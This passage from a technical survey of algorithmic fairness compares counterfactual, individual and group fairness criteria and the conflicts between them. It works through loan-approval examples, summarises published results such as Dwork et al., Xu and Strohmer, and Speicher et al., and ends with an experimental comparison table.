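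A cruder test changes the sensitive attribute and leaves every other feature unchanged. Benítez-Peña and colleagues call this altered record a counterfactual too. The lender in the example passes this test because it ignores sex and the woman's income stays at 40,000. But the test ignores the sensitive attribute's effects on other features. For example, *A Proof System with Causal Labels (Part II)* (2025) notes that gender affects job opportunities, so someone of a different gender would probably have a different income. The two tests give the same result only if the sensitive attribute has no effect on the other features the model uses.

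The two tests can also disagree in the opposite direction. If the lender judged income relative to the average for each sex, the woman and her counterpart would both be 5,000 above average and get the same decision, which satisfies counterfactual fairness. But changing only her recorded sex would place her 5,000 below the average for men, so the lender would fail the cruder test. Kusner and colleagues give a similar example from car insurance, in which members of one race are more likely to drive red cars but no more likely to have accidents. Aggressive drivers of any race also prefer red cars, and they do have more accidents. An insurer that uses colour alone therefore overcharges that race. In a linear model, an insurer that uses both colour and race can separate aggression from race and treat people fairly.

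Counterfactual fairness can rule out perfect prediction. If prejudiced employers cause more defaults in one group, a lender that predicts every default correctly satisfies equalized odds but makes decisions that depend on group membership. Kusner and colleagues therefore recommend basing predictions on factors that the sensitive attribute does not influence.

### Is counterfactual fairness individual?

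Kusner and colleagues call counterfactual fairness an "individual-level definition", and *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) describes it as the most popular way to make sense of individual fairness. In *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, Rosenblatt and Witter (2022) argue that it amounts to a group definition. They claim that any algorithm that satisfies counterfactual fairness also satisfies statistical parity, and that any algorithm that satisfies statistical parity can be trivially modified to satisfy counterfactual fairness.

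The first half of the claim holds in simple cases. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (2025) proves it for a model of university admissions without confounding (hidden common causes). Silva (2024), who helped create the original definition, shows in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* that the second half fails. The counterexample resembles the lender who judges income relative to the average for each sex. If incomes are spread in the same way around both averages, that lender approves men and women at equal rates. But the decisions are counterfactually fair only if each woman would have had the same relative position had she been a man. Discrimination might instead lower some women's incomes far more than others' without changing the overall spread of women's incomes.

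No experiment could settle which is true, because nobody can observe the same person's income both as a woman and as a man. Silva's example refutes the claimed equivalence, but it also means a lender can never fully verify counterfactual fairness from data. Kusner and colleagues accept that such causal models rest on strong assumptions.

*Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (2018) finds that counterfactual fairness resembles both group and individual definitions. It is a causal analogue of statistical parity, but if a researcher replaces the imagined person with a closely matched real one, it looks much like Dwork and colleagues' rule. That rule, however, limits the difference in treatment for every pair of people, not only for the closest matches. Without a real match, counterfactual fairness does not fit easily with Ben-David and colleagues' test, because one of the two people needed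 as evidence does not exist.

### Versions that a model can learn

A lender can check the Lipschitz condition for every pair of past applicants, but the model may still violate it for the next applicant. *Probably Approximately Metric-Fair Learning* (Rothblum and Yona, 2018) shows that this makes perfect fairness hard to learn. The paper constructs a task for which a perfectly fair and accurate model exists, but under standard cryptographic assumptions, any efficient method that guarantees perfect fairness can do little better than guessing.

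Their approximate version allows a small share of pairs, α, to break the rule, and adds a small allowance, γ, to every distance:

P(|f(x) − f(x′)| > d(x, x′) + γ) ≤ α

Here x and x′ are two people drawn at random. With enough training data, a model that meets this condition on the sample will very probably come close to meeting it in the whole population. However, individuals and small groups are no longer guaranteed fair treatment. The 200 loan applicants in the earlier example form 19,900 pairs, and each applicant appears in 199 (1%) of them. If α is 1%, the lender could treat one applicant unfairly compared with everybody else and still meet the condition.

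Rothblum and Yona assume that the learner knows the whole similarity metric. Kim, Reingold and Rothblum (2018), in *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness*, assume only that a panel of experts can rate how similar the two individuals are in each of a random sample of pairs. Their definition, metric multifairness, requires that in each of many sets of pairs, the average difference in scores exceeds the average distance under the metric by only a small amount.

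The choice of sets matters. If a lender compares only two racial groups as a whole, and one has better credit on average, the average distance between them is large. The lender could then score unqualified members of one group above qualified members of the other. Kim and colleagues therefore use a large collection of overlapping sets defined by simple combinations of features, much as multicalibration does for calibration. The number of expert ratings needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of sets, so going from a thousand sets to a million roughly doubles the number of ratings.

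If the pairs in a set are very similar on average, most of them also get some individual protection. For example, if the average distance and the allowance are both 0.01, at least 90% of the pairs must have score gaps no more than 0.2 above their distance, on a scale from −1 to 1. This limit is loose and doesn't cover the other 10%. In return, a lender can use the method for post-processing with only the experts' ratings and the model's existing predictions.

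### Is similar treatment enough?

A model that gives everyone the same score satisfies the Lipschitz condition whatever the metric. Dwork and colleagues acknowledge this and rely on the decision-maker's interests to rule it out, since a lender that profits from good loans will not want to refuse everybody. Fleisher replies that the problem lies in the definition itself. A university that rejects every applicant treats similar people similarly, but those who could have succeeded there can still complain of unfairness. So can people assessed by a reoffending tool if its designers raise everyone's risk score by an equal amount for no reason.

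Fleisher finds unconvincing the possible reply that these people have suffered some other wrong, such as injustice, because "unfair" seems an apt word for the applicants' complaint and because a definition that permits such decisions would do little to make models more ethical. The appeal to the decision-maker's interests is also weaker outside lending, since a court that worries mainly about releasing dangerous people may benefit from inflated risk scores.

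Requiring similar decisions for similar people can leave someone worse off without helping anyone else. Ben-David and colleagues describe a group of similar people in which only one gets a favourable decision. The fix that changes the fewest decisions is to refuse that person too.

Fleisher next objects that the rule presupposes the moral judgments it should provide. One university's model favors white applicants because racism on campus and in the job market makes them more likely to succeed. Another university's model adds points to Black applicants' test scores to allow for possible bias in the test and less access to preparation. Each model satisfies the Lipschitz condition under some metric, and similarity alone cannot show which metric is acceptable. Fleisher grants that once people have made that judgment, a metric can usefully collect their views and expose decisions that conflict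 with them. This makes individual fairness a tool for checking consistency, to use alongside group metrics.

Some values may also be impossible to measure on a single scale. In another of Fleisher's examples, an admissions committee cannot choose between Bridget, who volunteers for charity, and Claire, who wins science competitions. Claire then raises her test score by 20 points, and the committee still cannot choose. If indecision means that both are equally far from the ideal applicant, Claire must be as far from the ideal as Bridget both before and after her score rises, which is impossible because the higher score moves only Claire closer. This argument assumes that indecision is an exact tie, but a threshold rule needs only a judgment that the two are similar enough to deserve similar scores.

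### Where the metric comes from

Even a usable metric may carry existing bias. Rothblum and Yona suggest credit scores as a natural source of distances, but Kim and colleagues warn that these scores may encode past discrimination. In *Gerrymandering Individual Fairness*, Räz (2023) argues that individual fairness is a very weak requirement for some choices of features and metric. In *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness*, Binns (2019) argues that such measures do not treat people as individuals.

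Dwork and colleagues reply that lenders and universities already use similarity metrics, often implicitly, and that publishing them would let people challenge and improve them. But someone still has to define a first version, and *The Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning* (2018) observes that this would seem to require solving a difficult fairness problem. For this reason, it doubts that individual fairness can be made practical yet.

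The metric has to contain moral judgments that no dataset supplies, so an obvious approach is to ask people. Fleisher warns that averaging many answers removes random errors but keeps any prejudice the respondents share. Still, someone who could never write a formula for similarity may recognise two applicants who deserve the same treatment. In *Operationalizing Individual Fairness with Pairwise Fair Representations*, Lahoti, Gummadi and Weikum (2019) build on this ability by using human judgments about which pairs of people are similar, so nobody has to specify a distance.

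## When group and individual fairness conflict

Dana belongs to group A and Eli to group B. Both apply for a loan, and the lender's model gives each a score of 0.55. The lender wants to approve the same share of each group. Group A scores higher on average, so the lender sets a threshold of 0.6 for group A and 0.5 for group B. Eli gets the loan and Dana does not. A single threshold of 0.55 would give both a loan, but it would also approve a larger share of group A than of group B.

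Wu and colleagues describe the same conflict in COMPAS. Any fixed threshold separates some defendants whose scores are almost equal. If each group has its own threshold, even defendants with the same score may get different classifications, which cannot happen with a single threshold.

### How large a gap individual fairness allows

A model can satisfy individual fairness and still approve far more of one group than of another. Dwork and colleagues worked out how much more. They assume that the model meets the Lipschitz condition, so two people's chances of a loan differ by no more than the distance between them. The largest possible gap then depends on the earth mover's distance between the groups, also known as the Wasserstein distance. Imagine each group as a pile of earth spread over the range of applicants' features. The earth mover's distance is the smallest average distance that someone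 would have to move the earth in one pile to give it the shape of the other. For two groups of equal size, this means pairing each member of group A with a member of group B so that the average distance within pairs is as small as possible. If W(A, B) is that distance, then:

|average score in A − average score in B| ≤ W(A, B)

This limit holds because, however the members of the two groups are paired, the scores within each pair differ by no more than the distance between the two people. The groups' average scores therefore differ by no more than the average distance within pairs, even for the pairing that makes that average smallest. Dwork and colleagues also prove that if no two people are more than 1 apart, some model that meets the condition reaches the limit.

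Suppose the lender knows one relevant feature, x, and the distance between two applicants is the difference in x. Five applicants in group B have values of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5. Five in group A have values of 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, each 0.3 higher. Pairing the applicants across groups by rank gives an average distance of 0.3, and no pairing can give a smaller average because the group averages are 0.3 apart. The model f(x) = x meets the Lipschitz condition, and its average scores are 0.6 in group A and 0.3 in group B, which is the largest gap the theorem allows.

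Other individually fair models leave a smaller gap. With f(x) = 0.3 + 0.5x the gap is 0.15, and there is no gap if everyone gets the same score. The theorem is most useful when the groups are close together, because every individually fair model must then come close to statistical parity. When the groups are far apart, a lender can satisfy individual fairness and still leave a large gap.

### Keeping the condition within each group

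Dwork and colleagues give an example of how a hostile lender could satisfy individual fairness while excluding most of a minority. In their example, 100 of 1,000 people belong to the minority. The similarity metric divides everyone into a low-credit cluster and a high-credit cluster, with people very similar within each cluster and very different between them. The low-credit cluster contains 90 members of the minority and 90 of the other 900 people. The lender shows everyone in this cluster an advertisement designed to drive them away. Similar people get similar treatment, but the lender drives away 90% of the minority and only 10% of everyone else.

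Adding statistical parity would prevent this, but the two requirements together would almost entirely prevent the lender from using credit. If people in the low-credit cluster have a chance p of seeing the lender's best offer, and people in the high-credit cluster have a chance q, the average chance is 0.9p + 0.1q for the minority and 0.1p + 0.9q for everyone else. These averages are equal only if p = q.

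Dwork and colleagues therefore suggest requiring parity and applying the Lipschitz condition only to pairs within the same group. Their method first matches each member of group B with one or more members of group A, keeping the total distance between matched people as small as possible while giving similar members of group B similar matches. The lender then chooses individually fair scores for group A and gives each member of group B the score of their match, or an average if there are several.

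In the example with ten applicants, each member of group B matches the person in group A who is 0.3 higher. If the lender scores group A with f(x) = x, it scores group B with x + 0.3, so the applicant in group B at 0.1 receives 0.4. Both groups then average 0.6, and similar people within each group still get similar scores. However, similar people in different groups may get different scores. An applicant with x = 0.4 scores 0.7 in group B and 0.4 in group A.

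The matching limits how much the scores violate individual fairness between groups. Each member of group B has a largest violation, which is the most by which their score gap with anyone in group A exceeds the distance between them. The average of these largest violations cannot exceed the average distance moved, which here is 0.3. Matching by distance also helps protect qualified members of group B. If the lender could ignore all comparisons between groups, it could reach parity by approving unqualified people in group B and later use their defaults to justify refusing the whole group.

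Distances between groups may be less reliable than distances within a group, which is one reason to relax the condition between groups. Dwork and colleagues also consider correcting the distances. If unequal access to resources has held back people in group B, its strongest members may really resemble the strongest members of group A. Suppose the lender adds 0.3 to x for everyone in group B before measuring distance. The earth mover's distance falls to zero, and the scores from the matching now satisfy the Lipschitz condition for every pair. The ten scores are the same as before, so whether they are individually fair depends on the metric.

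### Does correcting for parity have to break individual fairness?

Benítez-Peña and colleagues give a short argument that it does, at least in post-processing. A lender has a trained model whose scores differ between groups, and wants to achieve statistical parity while changing the scores as little as possible. The correction, T, has to treat the groups differently. For some original score ŷ, it therefore gives a member of group A and a member of group B different new scores. Their original scores were the same, so the distance between them is zero, and the Lipschitz condition with constant L fails:

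|T(ŷ, A) − T(ŷ, B)| > 0 = L × d(ŷ, ŷ)

A larger constant would not help, because any number multiplied by zero is zero.

The weak point in the argument is d(ŷ, ŷ), which measures the distance between two people by their original scores. Individual fairness compares the people themselves, and two people can get the same score for different reasons. One may have a high income and heavy debts, and the other a low income and no debts. If the similarity metric puts them 0.2 apart, individual fairness allows their new scores to differ by 0.1. The argument holds only if people with equal original scores are equal in every way that matters for the loan.

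That premise is doubtful when the original model is unfair. Suppose that, because of poor records, the model underestimates everyone in group B by 0.1. Eli's score of 0.55 then represents a 65% chance of repaying, while Dana's represents 55%. The thresholds of 0.6 for group A and 0.5 for group B amount to a single threshold of 0.6 on the true chance of repayment, so the lender is treating Dana and Eli differently because their chances of repaying differ. Wu and colleagues likewise note that when the data are biased against a group, separate thresholds can make predictions better reflect real probabilities. If the scores are equally accurate for both groups, however, Dana has good grounds for complaint.

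Xu and Strohmer (2024), in *On the (In)Compatibility Between Group Fairness and Individual Fairness*, prove a more careful version of the result. Their correction achieves statistical parity with the smallest squared change in scores, which excludes trivial solutions such as giving everyone the same score. For two groups of equal size, it averages the scores of people who hold the same rank in each group. If x is the original score in the example with ten applicants, the lowest-ranked applicants in groups A and B move from 0.4 and 0.1 to 0.25, and the highest-ranked move from 0.8 and 0.5 to 0.65. Everyone in group A loses 0.15 and everyone in group B gains 0.15, so of two applicants who both started at 0.4, the one in group A ends up at 0.25 and the one in group B at 0.55.

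Xu and Strohmer show that this correction violates the Lipschitz condition for every constant if the original scores fail parity and the correction can be applied to any score from either group. Partial corrections also violate it. If the lender moves scores only a tenth of the way towards parity, the two applicants who started at 0.4 end up 0.03 apart, but the condition still requires their scores to be equal. Adding random noise that averages to zero does not help, because their expected scores still differ.

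Whether group and individual fairness conflict can depend on the requirement to handle any score. Suppose group B's scores run from 0.1 to 0.3 and group A's from 0.6 to 0.8. The correction adds 0.25 to every score in group B and subtracts 0.25 from every score in group A. The closest applicants from different groups, at 0.3 and 0.6, move to 0.55 and 0.35. Their gap falls from 0.3 to 0.2, and no other pair breaks the condition. A violation would appear only if someone in group B later scored, say, 0.6. Xu and Strohmer reasonably expect a model to handle such a score, but a lender checking only its current applicants might find no conflict.

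The result also extends to distances based on applicants' features instead of their scores. These distances leave out group membership, so members of groups A and B with the same recorded features count as identical. This avoids judging similarity by the original score alone, but it still assumes that the same record means the same thing in both groups. Someone who thinks discrimination has distorted the records can reject that assumption without disputing the proof.

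### How much tolerance would be enough?

Group and individual fairness can be compatible if individual fairness allows a fixed tolerance. In Xu and Strohmer's version, people whose original scores differ by less than ε must receive new scores that differ by less than δ. If the correction that achieves full parity changes nobody's score by more than M, two people who start less than ε apart end up less than ε + 2M apart, even if their scores move in opposite directions. The correction therefore satisfies this version of individual fairness whenever δ is at least ε + 2M.

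For the ten applicants, M is 0.15. If ε is 0.05, the lender can be sure of full parity only with a tolerance of 0.35, so two nearly identical people could have a 30% and a 64% chance of a loan. With a tolerance of 0.2, the lender can close (0.2 − 0.05)/0.3, or half, of the gap between the group averages, reducing it from 0.3 to 0.15. Few people would call a tolerance of 0.35 individual fairness, so the compatibility result is most helpful when the original gap is small or partial parity is acceptable.

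Xu and Strohmer applied the calculation to the records of 20,454 law students, predicting grades and treating race (white or non-white) as the sensitive attribute. For a linear model, they estimated that the largest change in anyone's predicted grade was at most 0.959, so the guarantee of full parity requires δ to exceed ε by about 1.92 on the scale of the grades. The gap needed may be smaller, because 0.959 is an upper limit. The experiment illustrates the size of the tolerances but does not test whether anyone would accept them.

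Xu and Strohmer see the conflict as one between two kinds of similarity. Their correction gives the same score to people who rank the same within their own groups, such as the middle applicants at 0.6 and 0.3, who both move to 0.45. Individual fairness, as they define it, compares people by their position in the whole population. Similarly, a college that predicts grades can treat a man and a woman alike either because both are at the 70th percentile for their sex or because both have the same test score.

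### Lotteries that treat similar people differently

Corrections for equalized odds can violate individual fairness even within a single group. Hardt and colleagues' method sometimes needs two thresholds per group. A lender would then refuse everyone below the lower threshold, approve everyone above the upper one, and give everyone in between the same chance of a loan. *Equalised Odds Is Not Equal Individual Odds* (Small, Sokol and colleagues, 2023) applies this method to a credit-scoring example and compares three white applicants.

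| Credit score | Chance of a loan | Risk of default |
|---|---|---|
| 24.5 | 0% | 1.03 times that of the applicant with 25 |
| 25 | 50% | 6.6 times that of the applicant with 49.5 |
| 49.5 | 50% | Lowest of the three |

An extra half point on the credit score raises the applicant's chance from zero to 50%, although the risk barely changes. The next 24.5 points make no difference to that chance, although the risk falls sharply. The lender gives Black applicants between their own two thresholds a 97.2% chance, which it never gives white applicants, and it never gives Black applicants a 50% chance. Small and colleagues consider this a separate form of unfairness.

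They replace the fixed chance with a smooth curve, along which an applicant's chance rises steadily with the score. They limit the curve's steepness so that a small change in score can't cause a large change in the chance of a loan. The curve also passes through every chance between 0% and 100%, so members of both groups can reach 97.2%, though at different scores. In tests on credit scores for four racial groups and on COMPAS data for four combinations of race and sex, the curves improved individual fairness while preserving equalized odds and accuracy.

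This success would not contradict Xu and Strohmer even if the group definitions were the same. Small and colleagues assume that people in different groups are never similar, because the lender applies a different curve to each group. Like Dwork and colleagues' matching method, their solution protects people only from unequal treatment within their own group. It shows that the sharp jumps were avoidable, but it does not protect Dana from unequal treatment relative to Eli.

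### Beliefs about what caused the gap

In *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness*, Binns argues that the real disagreement is about why groups differ. Suppose a college finds that one group has lower scores on the SAT, a US admissions test. If the college believes adversity lowers that group's scores by 100 points on average, it can use a group measure that requires equal admission rates, or an individual measure that treats a score of 1,500 from that group as similar to 1,600 from another. If it believes the difference comes from personal choices, it can use a group measure that requires its predictions to be equally well calibrated for both groups, or an individual measure that judges similarity by raw scores.

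| Belief about the gap | Individual measure | Group measure |
|---|---|---|
| Personal choices caused it | Distance based on raw features | Equal calibration |
| Unjust structures caused it | Distance adjusted for group | Statistical parity |

Individual and group fairness seem to conflict when someone compares a raw similarity metric with statistical parity, because the two reflect different beliefs about whether to correct for injustice. A similarity metric adjusted for injustice would conflict with equal calibration for the same reason, except that the individual measure would now be the one that corrects for injustice. Binns sees the COMPAS dispute as the same disagreement, but between two group measures.

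The example with ten applicants partly supports this. Adding 0.3 to every x in group B removed the conflict, but that adjustment assumes that injustice caused the whole gap. If injustice caused half of it, the lender should add only 0.15, which leaves the groups 0.15 apart under the corrected metric. Full parity would then require different scores for people whom the corrected metric treats as equals. The lender could choose a group measure that allows a gap of 0.15, but it would need to estimate how much of the original gap is unjust, and it is much harder to agree on that than to agree that injustice exists. Binns acknowledges that such assumptions are difficult to establish, and adds that people may reasonably dispute the decision-maker's right to choose them.

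Even measures that reflect the same belief can give different results. For example, equal calibration can miss redlining that a similarity metric based on applicants' finances would expose.

Poe and El Mestari (2023), in *The Flawed Foundations of Fair Machine Learning*, share Fleisher's view that individual fairness depends on a prior moral judgment about who is similar. But they reject the view that the trade-off between accuracy and equal outcomes is only a matter of perspective. If groups really differ in the outcome a model predicts, accurate predictions will also differ, whatever caused the difference.

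Binns's own lending example shows where this objection applies. A bank finds that women have worse repayment records than men, partly because clerks gave men more time to pay and partly because more women are single parents with unpredictable expenses. The clerks' leniency makes the records misleading, so correcting for it should make predictions more accurate. The expenses do make repayment harder, so a bank that adjusts for them must expect more defaults, whatever it believes caused the difference in repayment. It may still have good moral reasons to adjust.

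Supporters of individual fairness can use the impossibility results against parity only after showing that their chosen distance is fair. Supporters of parity can answer Dana's complaint by arguing that equal scores hide unequal circumstances, but they have to show how unequal those circumstances are.

### Individual fairness and individual justice

Some people may prefer individual fairness because it seems to judge applicants as individuals rather than as members of a group. Binns distinguishes it from individual justice, the idea that each case should be assessed on its own facts, without generalising from similar cases. A model cannot assess people this way because it gives everyone with the same recorded features the same prediction, based on how earlier people with those features behaved. Binns therefore sees individual fairness as closer to group fairness with very small groups.

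Individual fairness and individual justice can require opposite decisions. Suppose two loan applicants have identical records with three missed payments, but one missed them during a hospital stay that the data do not show. Individual fairness requires the model to treat the two alike, while individual justice may require a loan officer to treat them differently. One argument for human review is that a person can consider facts the model lacks. Binns suggests that if individual justice is the main concern, a better similarity metric will not address it, and an organisation should reconsider whether to use machine learning for the decision at all.

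### Can a group criterion do the same work?

Eva (2024), in *Individual Fairness, Base Rate Tracking and the Lipschitz Condition*, proposes applying the principle behind individual fairness to groups. The resulting criterion, base rate tracking, requires the difference between two groups' average scores to equal the difference between their base rates. If 50% of group A and 20% of group B would repay a loan, their average scores should differ by 0.3.

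Base rate tracking requires the difference in scores between groups to be no larger than the difference in their base rates. This is the Lipschitz condition with groups in place of people and base rates in place of the similarity metric. The difference in scores must also be no smaller, so a lender cannot satisfy base rate tracking by giving everyone the same score when base rates differ. Fleisher found that identical scores do satisfy the Lipschitz condition.

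The main attraction is that an evaluator can compare groups' base rates directly, without defining similarity between individuals. Eva considers several ways to define similarity and finds them all unsatisfactory. A lender could train a second model to find the features that best predict repayment and use them to measure distance, but then someone would have to check whether the second model is fair. Equally accurate models may also rely on different features and produce different distances. If applicants choose the metric, someone who underestimates racism might choose one that hides it. Human judges may build their own prejudices into the metric.

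Base rates can be hard to measure, since a lender does not know how many refused applicants would have repaid, and they may also result from discrimination. Eva replies that discrimination would cause the same problem for a metric built from predictive features, and that a decision-maker can still give a disadvantaged group preferential treatment after receiving fair predictions. But someone who wants the predictions themselves to offset past injustice would reject base rate tracking, because it rules out equal average scores whenever base rates differ.

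Eva notes that base rate tracking also conflicts with equalized odds in all but trivial cases. The original loan model, for example, satisfies equalized odds, but its approval rates differ by 18 percentage points while the base rates differ by 30. Under equalized odds, the formula for approval rates implies that the two gaps can match only if the model approves every repayer and no one else.

Base rate tracking is weakest at detecting unfair treatment of particular people within a group, which is where individual fairness is most useful. Suppose a lender swaps the scores of a well-qualified and a poorly qualified applicant, both in group B. The group's average score stays the same, so base rate tracking misses the swap, but the Lipschitz condition could expose it by comparing either applicant with someone similar. Eva answers that this comparison needs a metric nobody knows how to justify,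 that one swap need not be unfair to group B as a whole, and that error rates or calibration would reveal many such swaps. The last point is persuasive for a widespread pattern, but it does not help a single applicant whose score was swapped. To identify that person's complaint, an evaluator needs only a defensible judgment that two particular people are similar, not a complete metric.

*Does calibration mean what they say it means* (2024) raises a further difficulty, known as the reference class problem, which is that everyone belongs to many groups and these can have different base rates. The paper mainly criticizes the argument that calibration is fair because it makes a score mean the same thing in every group. It argues that base rate tracking relies on a similar assumption, that a group's base rate applies to each member. For example, an applicant in group B may also belong to a smaller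 set of people with steady jobs and no missed payments, 60% of whom repay, compared with 20% of group B as a whole. Before using either figure to judge how the lender treated that applicant, someone has to decide which group is relevant. Base rate tracking can avoid this problem if it is used only to compare groups, but then it doesn't show whether the lender treated any particular applicant fairly.

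## Measuring and balancing both kinds of fairness in one model

A lender that cannot fully satisfy both group and individual fairness still has to choose among imperfect models. Under most definitions, a model only passes or fails. Even when the lender can measure the size of a failure, a gap between approval rates and a violation of the Lipschitz condition are different quantities that are hard to weigh against each other. In *A Unified Approach to Quantifying Algorithmic Unfairness*, Speicher, Heidari and colleagues (2018) measure group and individual unfairness on one scale by adapting the methods economists use to measure how unequal incomes are across a population and how much of that inequality lies between groups.

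### One index for individuals and groups

Speicher and colleagues give each person a benefit, b, that compares the decision with the true outcome:

b = Ŷ − Y + 1

Anyone who gets the correct decision has a benefit of 1, whether it is an approval or a refusal. Someone who gets a loan and does not repay it has a benefit of 2, and someone refused who would have repaid has a benefit of 0. The evaluator then computes a generalized entropy index:

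E = 1/[nα(α−1)] × Σ[(b/μ)<sup>α</sup> − 1]

Here n is the number of people, μ is the average benefit, and α is a constant that sets how strongly the index reacts to unusually large benefits. The index is zero when everyone has the same benefit. With α = 2, the value used in the paper's experiments, the original loan model gives these results:

| | Group A | Group B | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit 2 (approved, would not repay) | 10 | 16 | 26 |
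| Benefit 1 (correct decision) | 80 | 80 | 160 |
| Benefit 0 (refused, would repay) | 10 | 4 | 14 |
| Average benefit | 1.00 | 1.12 | 1.06 |

The average of b² is 1.32, so the index is ½ × (1.32/1.06² − 1), or about 0.087.

The evaluator finds how much of this inequality lies between the groups by replacing each person's benefit with their group's average and recomputing the index. The average of the squares is (1.00² + 1.12²)/2 = 1.1272, which gives an index of about 0.0016, less than 2% of the total. The remaining 0.086 is inequality within the groups, a weighted sum of the index for group A (0.100) and for group B (0.074).

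Some measures of inequality, such as the Gini index, do not split this neatly. The split depends on how finely the evaluator divides the population. If the lender divided each group further by sex, the between-group part could grow but never shrink. If every applicant were a separate group, the between-group part would equal the whole index.

The split explains how reducing inequality between groups can increase total inequality. Suppose a lender chooses the model with the lowest total index among those that meet an accuracy requirement. Every other model that meets the requirement has a higher total, so if its between-group part is smaller, its within-group part must be larger by more than that reduction. Speicher and colleagues found an example in the COMPAS data. They used an existing training method to bring white and non-white defendants closer to the same rate of being wrongly flagged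 as future offenders. As they tightened the constraint, inequality among white defendants rose almost continuously, and total inequality also rose over part of the range.

### Choosing what counts as a benefit

The between-group part of the loan model is small, but that does not make the gap between the groups unimportant. The result depends heavily on the benefit function:

| Benefit | Index | Between-group part |
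|---|---|---|
| Prediction minus truth plus one | 0.087 | 0.0016 |
| 1 for an approval, 0 for a refusal | 0.72 | 0.024 |
| 1 for a correct decision, 0 for an error | 0.125 | 0 |

When approval is the benefit, the between-group part measures departure from statistical parity. The model fails the 80% benchmark, even though the gap of 18 percentage points in approval rates accounts for only about 3% of the index. Most of the inequality is between approved and refused people in the same group.

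Group size also affects the between-group part. Speicher and colleagues describe two groups that make up 70% and 30% of the people who should get a negative decision. If the false positive rate is 80% in the larger group and 60% in the smaller one, the between-group part is 0.06. If the rates are swapped, it is 0.04. In this example, the same gap counts for less when the minority has the higher error rate, although Speicher and colleagues present the sensitivity to group size as an advantage over a simple difference in rates.

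The index also measures something different from Dwork and colleagues' individual fairness. It compares people by what they turned out to deserve, so it needs no similarity metric. Suppose two applicants with identical records both get loans, and only one repays. The decisions satisfy the Lipschitz condition, but the applicants' benefits are 1 and 2, so the index rises. Part of the unfairness it measures therefore comes from the difficulty of predicting repayment.

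Unlike the Lipschitz condition, the index can penalise a model that treats everyone identically. Refusing all 200 applicants gives an index of 0.27. Approving all 200 gives 0.042, less than half the value for the original model, even though 130 of them would not repay. The index is lower when everyone is approved because it depends on the ratios between benefits, and benefits of 1 and 2 are closer in ratio than benefits of 0 and 1. Speicher and colleagues acknowledge that the model with the lowest index can be far less accurate than the best available one.

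The stricter threshold for group B lowers the index to 0.081 and the between-group part to 0.0003, even though it refuses more of group B's repayers. Both fall because the threshold avoids bad loans, which the formula counts as undeserved advantages. Someone who thinks that such loans harm the borrower would not assign them a benefit of 2 and would need a different index.

### Two penalties in one training objective

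An index can rank finished models, but a lender may want to build both kinds of fairness into training. The usual way is to add two penalties to the quantity that training minimises:

prediction loss + λ<sub>G</sub> × group penalty + λ<sub>I</sub> × individual penalty

The group penalty might be the gap in approval rates, and the individual penalty might be the average score gap between similar people. The weights λ<sub>G</sub> and λ<sub>I</sub> set how much accuracy the lender will give up to reduce each penalty.

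The ten applicants from the previous section, whose scores each had to move by 0.15 for full parity, show how this works. Suppose the lender goes a fraction t of the way. Let the prediction loss be the average squared change in the scores, the group penalty the gap between group averages, and the individual penalty the most by which any two people's score gap exceeds their distance. The objective is then:

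(0.15t)² + λ<sub>G</sub> × 0.3(1 − t) + λ<sub>I</sub> × 0.3t

It is lowest at t = (λ<sub>G</sub> − λ<sub>I</sub>)/0.15, as long as that lies between 0 and 1.

| λ<sub>G</sub> | λ<sub>I</sub> | Change in each score | Gap between groups | Largest individual violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.30 |
| 0.15 | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.30 | 0 |

Each row is a point on the Pareto frontier for this family of corrections, and other weights give the points between them. With more complicated models, a weighted sum can miss parts of the frontier. The calculation gives no reason to prefer one row over another. Benítez-Peña and colleagues find little guidance in the research on setting such weights, which is one reason to try to learn them from people's answers.

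### Changing the data or the outputs instead

The survey by Benítez-Peña and colleagues covers 16 works that address both kinds of fairness and classifies them by mechanism and by when they intervene.

| When | Mechanisms |
|---|---|
| Before training | Edit features or labels; give some people more weight; replace people's features with a new representation; add copies of people with a different sensitive attribute |
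| During training | Add penalties; penalise score gaps between similar pairs; train against an adversary that tries to guess each person's group |
| After training | Set thresholds by group; change decisions only for people near the threshold |

These categories overlap because a method can both add altered copies to the data and penalise the model for treating a copy differently from the original.

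A new representation of the data can serve both group and individual fairness without a trade-off in the final model's objective. For example, a lender could replace each applicant's record with the nearest of 50 typical profiles. Applicants who share a profile get the same score, which treats similar people alike. If each profile also contains the same proportions of groups A and B as the whole population, the two groups have equal approval rates. The two kinds of fairness can still conflict, because the lender may have to put dissimilar people together to balance the profiles.

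About 60% of the surveyed methods act during training. This gives the developer the most direct control, but it requires access to the model and can be slow. One adversarial method takes 30 to 45 minutes on a standard income dataset, and a method that compares altered copies can take several hours. Adjusting outputs often takes less computation, and it also works on a model that a lender has bought. Small and colleagues' smooth curves, for example, are easy to compute. Most methods at any stage require each person's sensitive attribute during training, which many organisations do not record.

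### Where both improved and where they did not

Pérez-Peralta, Benítez-Peña and Lillo (2026), in *On the use of graph models to achieve individual and group fairness*, tested a method that spreads scores through a network of people. In its simplest form, the network links each person to their nearest neighbours in the data, and at each step a person's score moves towards those of their neighbours. Another version links each person to an artificial point representing their group, and links these points to each other to pull the group averages together.

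They compared these models with ordinary logistic regression on three datasets. German Credit records the credit risk of 1,000 people, with age as the sensitive attribute. COMPAS covers 6,172 defendants, with race as the sensitive attribute. Adult records whether 30,162 people earn more than $50,000 a year, with gender as the sensitive attribute. In the table, the group gap is the difference in positive prediction rates, in percentage points, and inconsistency is one minus the consistency score, as a percentage. Lower is better for both.

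| Dataset | Model | Accuracy | Group gap | Inconsistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | Logistic regression | 79.3% | 26.3 | 34.9 |
| German Credit | Neighbour network | 77.6% | 13.1 | 30.4 |
| COMPAS | Logistic regression | 95.5% | 10.0 | 6.2 |
| COMPAS | Neighbour network | 95.0% | 10.6 | 6.0 |
| Adult | Logistic regression | 80.5% | 6.6 | 7.3 |
| Adult | Neighbour network | 80.9% | 14.1 | 16.8 |

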